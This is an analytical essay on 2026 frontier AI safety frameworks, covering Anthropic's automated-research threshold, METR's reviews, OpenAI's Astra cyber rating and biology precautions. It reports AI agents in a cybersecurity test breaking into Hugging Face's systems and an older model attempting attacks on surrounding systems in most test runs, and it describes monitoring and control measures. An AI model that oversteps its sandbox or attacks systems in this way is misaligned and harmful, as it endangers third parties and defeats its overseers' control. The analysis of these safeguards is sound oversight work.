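Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher standard. The new policy kept part of the old requirement in a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, but Anthropic no longer had to judge whether its later models could do an entry-level researcher's whole job.

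### The three wordings of 2026

Version 3.0 kept the idea behind the old upper threshold, two years of progress in one. Readers soon pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles the amount of work each researcher does. Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant the first. It said on its website that the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy, but in the log attached to the policy it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, made to express its original intention better.

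The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which chip shortages would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. AI would then account for half of all progress. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a faster one. It wrote that it was trying to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop, and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

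The reasoning fits that aim, but the exclusion would leave a company in this position little opportunity to prepare. The company already depends on AI for half its progress, and its pace would double as soon as the chip shortage ended. It would then cross the threshold without any change in its models.

The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 compared progress with the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress averaged one unit a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 1.5 units a year in the fastest such period, version 3.0 would require two units in a year and version 3.4 three.

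The higher bar has a good justification. Progress sped up in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length, and people did most of that research. Under a threshold based on the slower years before, their success might have counted as automation. Version 2.2 had an even simpler flaw: it counted dramatic acceleration regardless of its cause, so a company could have crossed the threshold just by buying far more chips.

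### Why doubling research does not double progress

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a short calculation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power for training as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", as if the developers had simply used nine times as much computing power. Double the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

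$$9 \times 9 = 9^2 = 81$$

An eighteenfold scale-up would fall far short. If progress is r times as fast as normal, the year's scale-up is 9 to the power r.

| Rate of progress | Effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 9 |
| 1.5 | 27 |
| 1.97 | 76 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 729 |

In version 2.2, the same calculation used larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training run contributed about threefold. The product is about 35. Two years of progress in one would be 35 squared, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The precise figure meant little because one of the three factors was only an informal estimate.

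If AI lets every researcher do twice as much, that does not increase the supply of chips in the first example, so computing power still triples. Even if algorithms improve at twice their usual rate, they contribute only 3 × 3 = 9, and the total is 3 × 9 = 27. According to the table, that is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. To reach 81 with the same chips, algorithms would have to contribute 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

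Doubling research output will probably not double the rate of algorithmic progress either, because researchers share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, have to wait for long training runs to finish, and tend to try the best ideas first. If algorithmic progress grew only with the square root of research output, doubling that output would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and raise overall progress to about 1.2 times its normal rate. Doubling overall progress would require nine times the research output. The square root is only an assumption, but research very likely has diminishing returns of some kind.

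Measures of how busy a company is are therefore weak evidence of a crossing. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Even an accurate productivity figure could be compared with the threshold only after going through the calculation above.

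The threshold also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Lewis's objection about unequal steps matters here because the threshold is based on speed, not on a level of ability. Suppose the best model's time horizon grows from one hour to four in one year and from four hours to 32 in the next. Measured in doublings, progress is 1.5 times as fast in the second year, with three doublings instead of two. Measured in hours, it is more than nine times as fast, with a gain of 28 hours instead of three. Anthropic's example uses effective computing power, where each ninefold increase counts as the same amount of progress. That is a reasonable choice, but somebody still has to convert what models can do into that unit.

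### Saturated tests and staff surveys

Before 2026 Anthropic relied heavily on tests that gave models research tasks. Such a test can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold only while the model fails it. A pass shows that the model can do the test's tasks, but not whether it can do the job. By the time of the August 2026 risk report, the company's best task-based tests had saturated. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, and SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

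Anthropic also asked its staff how much the models helped them. Their answers cover real work, including the parts that no benchmark reproduces, but a few high estimates can skew the average. On the forum LessWrong, wunan discusses a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety) in which heavy users estimated their own speed-up. The median was 2x and the mean was above 3x. Five answers of 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 8x would give similar figures, with the 8x answer making up about half of the total.

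The post also expresses doubt that the answers are accurate, with good reason. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that does not mean people have become better at judging their own speed.

METR (2026) made this criticism in a May review of Anthropic's first risk report, published in February. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It thought the survey had too few participants, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of them could affect the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's overall argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

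Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself, which the public could see only in summary. METR recommended better surveys and more use of leading indicators, measurements that change before a faster trend appears in finished models. METR had seen some of the private evidence through other work with Anthropic, so its agreement that the risk was low carries more weight than an ordinary reader's would.

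Anthropic then shifted its focus from what a model can do in a test to how fast its models as a group are improving. This measure is closer to what the threshold describes, and no model can saturate it. But a rate of progress is visible only after several models have appeared, and the company has not released most of the relevant ones.

### The calculation of 1.97

The public version of Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July 2026, put the acceleration shown by the company's leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. The company thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

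Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which readers of the public version had no way of knowing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its findings on 5 November. Using the report's own figures, it calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fair criticism, although the public statement was true. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold scale-up and an acceleration of 2 to an 81-fold one, a difference far too small for anyone to measure.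 The public wording placed the company below two when it could not tell from its evidence whether it was above or below.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% would hold both views.

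METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

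The twofold estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. This matters because version 3.4 of the policy doesn't specify whose progress counts. It refers only to "the pace of AI progress", whereas version 2.2 specified the progress of the world's most capable model. Anthropic may have crossed the threshold if the phrase means its own progress, but probably has not if it means the whole industry's.

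The choice of models can also raise the estimated acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can support an argument for steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 and makes that explanation much less convincing. The comparison period matters even more. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already fast. On Epoch AI's index, progress before April 2024 was only about half as fast as afterwards, so a comparison with those earlier years might have given an acceleration factor of nearly four.

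Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. This matches 2 to the power 0.8, or 80% of a doubling on the multiplicative scale that Anthropic uses. The policy requires the total pace of progress to double and AI to be a substantial part of the cause, but AI need not double the pace by itself. A contribution of 1.7 is therefore enough if the total really has doubled.

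It counts in METR's favour that its researchers had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. That reason is plausible for a report about what speeds up AI development, but outsiders cannot check the main evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement.

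### The share filings and the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company's business and risks to investors, is dated 26 October. According to Zinner, the company warned in it that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR's two reports appeared three days later. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, went further than her colleagues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She compared the public assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. She had not worked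 on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. On 10 November, in a second amendment to the share filing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

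The two documents are consistent. The system card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's expectations for its research. Version 3.4 allows for both because Anthropic may "observe or expect" a doubling. The older AI R&D-5 threshold had similarly covered progress that the company "observed or projected". But earlier thresholds had led people to ask whether a particular model had crossed the line, and in this case the company crossed it before any of its models did.

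Counting expectations lets a company react before a faster trend shows up in benchmark results, which arrive after the research that produced them. Zinner quotes Anthropic's admission that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". The company had already missed one acceleration while it was happening, so it had good reason to act on a forecast.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot test the forecast. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the topics that the redactions prevented it from discussing. An expected doubling is also easier to declare, or to put off declaring, than an observed one. Two honest executives could disagree about the same forecast, and under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision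 about the company's risk assessments.

Anthropic also made the announcement in an unusual place, its share filing. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate statement about it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the filing first because companies can be sued for misleading investors about known risks. If so, securities law led Anthropic to disclose a safety decision that it had not yet made public under its voluntary policy.

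### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months.

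Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has separate levels for the two ideas that Anthropic combines. One level covers AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other covers a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI algorithms, at a roughly competitive cost. This is a lower bar than Anthropic's equivalent, which requires a model to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost.

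A company where AI had made every researcher much more productive and doubled the overall pace of progress would probably have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Under OpenAI's policy, it would probably have reached High but be far from Critical, which requires five times the normal rate. If the normal scale-up is ninefold a year, doubling the rate makes it 81-fold, while five times the rate makes it 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the result would depend on whether a doubling counts as substantial.

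OpenAI's High level is based on help to individual researchers, which a company can notice early, but a model could reach it while overall progress barely changes. Its Critical level has a fixed comparison year and a minimum duration, so one lucky model would not be enough. Anthropic's doubling falls between the two and arguably suits the danger best, since fivefold acceleration would leave very little time to react. But because the three companies use different measures, an announcement that one has crossed its threshold is little evidence that it is ahead of the others.

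### What the crossing required Anthropic to do

Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration would have required at least security against state-backed attackers. Version 3.4 lists comparable protection among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Its own plans at this threshold include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI systems to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic started some of this work early, and had launched the security research projects by April 2026.

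Two firmer duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", a term the policy applies to any model that crosses the automated research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give the full report to an independent reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company and who publishes an assessment. METR's work in the autumn resembled such a review, but Anthropic had invited it before announcing that any model had crossed the threshold.

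The other duty is to delay development until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A similar duty applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. If competitors are close behind and their safety measures are doubtful, which is probably the most likely situation, neither duty to delay applies, though the company says it might still pause.

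Basing the crossing on expected models makes these duties harder to apply. If no existing model is highly capable, the compulsory outside review does not yet apply to anything. The duty to delay can begin earlier, because it also covers models the company will "imminently" develop, but the filing gave no date for the models it expected. Anthropic could therefore reasonably hold that it had met the threshold and that neither duty had started.

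Anthropic wrote in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Lifland and colleagues drew conclusions faster. They had been among the best-known forecasters of rapid AI progress, yet METR's estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected that in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

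## Thresholds for biological and cyber abilities: acting before the evidence is certain

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stronger protections against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model could help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Both companies acted because they could not confidently show that their models were below the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks with Astra, the model whose puzzle scores depended heavily on its harness. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had crossed the cyber threshold.

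### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

A safety policy can require a company to add safeguards once it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability. A stricter policy requires safeguards unless the company can show that the model lacks the ability. The two policies lead to the same decision when a model is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, but they can differ when test results are worrying and inconclusive. A developer whose models keep improving will probably get such results at some point.

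When a test is saturated, the two rules lead to opposite decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results on a set of virology questions that experts answer correctly 22% of the time. A model that scored 5% probably couldn't coach a novice, so the company could rule the ability out. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, which is too high to rule the ability out but doesn't prove that the model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. If the company requires proof of danger before it acts, no score on this test will be enough, whereas if it requires proof of safety, it will have to apply safeguards to every equally strong model until somebody finds a better test.

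The stricter rule will sometimes impose unnecessary safeguards, which use computing power and block some legitimate users. Suppose the safeguards do 1 unit of harm in this way, and would prevent 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, so a company that waits until it is 95% sure would act far too late. The company may calculate differently, though, because it pays for the safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm.

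### The biological precautions of 2025

Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included better security for the model's weights. They also included classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information.

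Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main reasons for applying these protections to Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic applied the protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them, though it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them later. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold, so it did not extend the protections to that model.

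Anthropic had started preparing months earlier, when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and expected the next models to come near the threshold. It wanted to have the protections ready before it might need them, with time to fix their faults.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the системa had reached this level. Its earlier models had already been close, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that each improvement might look minor, but that several together could carry a model over the threshold.

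ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, and every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human baseline of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent still scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven invited experts rated it highly but found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

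The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI's reasoning is a good answer to the problem of risk creep, in which a series of models each add a little danger. It doesn't identify which small step crosses the threshold, but a company doesn't need to know that to be ready in time. The classification soon became routine. In August 2026 OpenAI treated both new models it was adding to ChatGPT as High in biology and in cybersecurity.

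### The trial with 153 novices

While the companies were making these decisions, researchers tested directly whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that model steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

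The main measure was whether participants completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, either on this measure or on any single task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any one model.

This result is relevant to Anthropic's decision because the trial included Claude Opus 4. By mid-2025 leading models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks, yet access to them did not measurably help novices finish the work. Those benchmarks therefore poorly predicted what a novice could do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

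But the trial could easily have missed a large benefit from the models, because success rates were far below the roughly 19% without models and 40% with them that the researchers had planned for. They calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. Many people would call that increase significant, and Anthropic's threshold refers to "significant" help without giving a number.

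There were also signs of a modest benefit. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. That range makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely.

The trial is therefore evidence against Opus 4 having been dangerous, but it only slightly weakens the case for protecting it. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If it had waited for them before adding protections, a model whose danger was uncertain would have been available without protections for nine months. Anthropic could now argue for removing the protections from Opus 4 itself, but the range of plausible effects is too wide to make that an obvious choice.

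A common and correct reply to the trial is that later models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as a worst case. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, an error that better models should make less often. But much of the evidence that later models are stronger comes from benchmarks, and the trial's results are a reason to doubt that benchmark scores carry over to laboratory work. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would settle much more than another set of benchmark questions.

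### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has had separate thresholds for existing ("non-novel") weapons and novel ones. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in May. The table compares the current wording (version 3.4) with the earlier wording (version 3.0).

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons, until May 2026 | Novel weapons, since May 2026 |
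|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People with a basic technical education | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Helps them significantly | Helps them significantly | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

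Anthropic called the rewriting a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card, but described it more accurately in the policy's own log, as a change that "revises" the threshold to follow the feared danger better. The new wording requires a more capable model, because replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than giving significant help, but it also covers less severe harm, because a weapon as bad as COVID-19 now counts. A model could therefore cross either version of the threshold without crossing the other.

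The new wording has some advantages, because a tester can compare a model with a specialist, whereas almost any useful tool gives some help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the policy now ignores every other way a model could help. Ten ordinary scientists who each work three times as fast might be as dangerous as a team that gains one brilliant colleague.

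Anthropic also argued that its earlier reasons for judging models below the old threshold would put them below the new one too. Even if that is correct, a later model could still have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and Mythos 5 may be an example. Anthropic judged that this model did not cross the novel threshold, but called it a "much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the help that the old wording described, although the old threshold also required weapons far worse than COVID-19.

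| Model | Non-novel threshold | Novel threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Protected as if crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, with much less confidence |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crossed | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |

The middle column shows Anthropic taking a precaution before it had a finding to support it. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with that knowledge make a known weapon. The safeguards were already in place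 by then, so the long uncertainty did little damage.

Anthropic treats uncertainty about the novel threshold differently. Under its 2025 policy, it would have had to show that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. Now it makes an overall judgement, and a tentative conclusion that the model is below the threshold is enough. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes this as a general change in version 3.0 from ruling thresholds in or out to assessing overall risk. The change makes some sense once most tests have saturated, but it also lets the company carry on as before when the evidence is unclear.

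The main evidence that the threshold has not been crossed is weak scientific judgement. *CB Threat Models* lists several weaknesses in Mythos Preview, including overcomplicated plans and difficulty telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without expert sessions or trials with people, because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Skipping those is reasonable if overall strength predicts dangerous ability, but Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on a few biological measures.

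Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons affects Anthropic's commitments less than one might expect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises ASL-3 protections for known weapons whatever its competitors do. If a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic would extend similar protections to more kinds of use and advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats. Much stronger security is only a recommendation for the industry, as it is for automated research.

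### OpenAI's Critical level and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity as well. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

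A Critical model needs strong safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do damage while the company is still training or testing it. OpenAI had just seen an example in the summer of 2026, when agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right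 safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes larger delays. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. These measures can't all be attributed to the threshold, because OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI introduced the extra monitoring of Astra on the day of the announcement, so that is easier to attribute to the threshold.

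The monitoring system applies the stricter burden of proof on a small scale. When it raises its most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is hard to interpret, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led sessions, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

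This is much stronger evidence than either company had for biology in 2025, because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer but can't let a novice build a real weapon. It still doesn't quite meet the threshold as worded. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's summary says that Astra works without a person guiding "each step", which is a weaker claim than working without human intervention. OpenAI evidently decided that waiting for examples from more systems would be a mistake, and it is reasonable to infer that a model able to break into these two could break into others.

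OpenAI then judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests when testers tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

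OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A Critical rating delays the product, but it is also evidence to security teams that the product is very good, so a developer has less reason to hide a high score in cybersecurity than in biology.

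Anthropic has had no comparable threshold since version 3.0 of its policy dropped the reference to cyber operations. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one. The company still gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, but outsiders have no stated cyber level to check such decisions against, as they do for OpenAI's decisions.

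### Alert thresholds and the width of a safety margin

Google DeepMind tries to detect that a model is approaching a dangerous ability before the model has it. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and its testers set an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

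The alert threshold has to be low enough to leave time to respond. In the worst case, a model falls just short of it in one round of tests. Its successors then improve unnoticed until the next round, and keep improving while the company prepares safeguards. The margin between the two thresholds therefore has to be at least

$$m = v\,(T + L) + e$$

Here v is the rate of progress in points per month, T is the number of months between tests, L is the number of months needed to prepare safeguards, and e allows for error in the test. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 and the test can be wrong by 5 points.

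| Points gained per month | Months between tests | Months to prepare | Margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 61 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 55 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 33 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 55 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 63 |

If the rate of progress doubles, the margin grows from 19 points to 33. Testing every month instead of every three months cuts the margin by 8 points, while having the safeguards ready beforehand cuts it by 16. Anthropic's early work on ASL-3 had this effect, because the company could turn on the protections as soon as it was unsure about Opus 4.

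Anthropic's policy once required tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from a threshold. The company tested again after a fourfold increase or three months, whichever came first. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in the company's own example, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the three-month limit applies. A sixfold increase takes about 9.8 months, and subtracting the three months between tests leaves 6.8 months to prepare. If progress is twice as fast, the sixfold increase takes only 4.9 months, and the same policy leaves 1.9 months.

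Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin, and that its methods could not predict one confidently. In the same revision, it extended the maximum gap between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. Better tests reduce the error e, but a longer gap requires a wider margin, and the policy no longer specified how wide the margin should be.

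A very wide margin makes alerts so common that people stop responding to them. Similarly, OpenAI learned little about danger from GPT-4o's score above the human baseline in virology. The formula also assumes steady progress. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to that of several ordinary releases, and a jump of 20 points would cross the entire 19-point margin in the table's first row at once.

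OpenAI's High level can serve as an early warning for Critical, and in cybersecurity the warning came about six months ahead. The company released its first model treated as High in February 2026 and found in August that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI still had not moved many of its research jobs to computers that met the new security rules.

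## How to write a threshold that still works after it is passed

Suppose that a company puts this sentence in its safety policy:

> A model that matches humans on test suite X has crossed the threshold.

Suite X is an imaginary set of 20 simulated company networks. A model passes one by breaking in and taking control of it without human help. When a model gets close to the threshold, the company will find that the threshold as written doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with, how much computing to allow or what the company has to do next. The indented additions below fill these gaps one at a time. Each would have prevented a failure of some earlier test or threshold, and each has a drawback.

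### Fixed tests or a reasoned argument

The sentence treats a score on X as if it were the danger itself. Language models passed the Winograd challenge without the common sense it stood for, and the same could happen here. A model might pass X because all 20 networks share one flaw, or fail X although it can break into real networks of another kind. The first addition separates the ability from the test:

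> The threshold is the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help. Suite X is the main indicator of this ability. If other evidence contradicts the result on X, the company publishes its reasons for preferring one or the other.

The drawback is that the company can now dispute an unwelcome score. People have long disagreed about how much room for argument a policy should leave. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, criticised Anthropic for replacing precise thresholds with general descriptions. Outsiders can check whether a model scored above 50% on a published set of tasks, but they have to trust the company's judgement on whether it gives "significant help".

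Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. The company's own history supports this approach, since the software tasks it used to test for self-copying models had probably stopped being useful within two years. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

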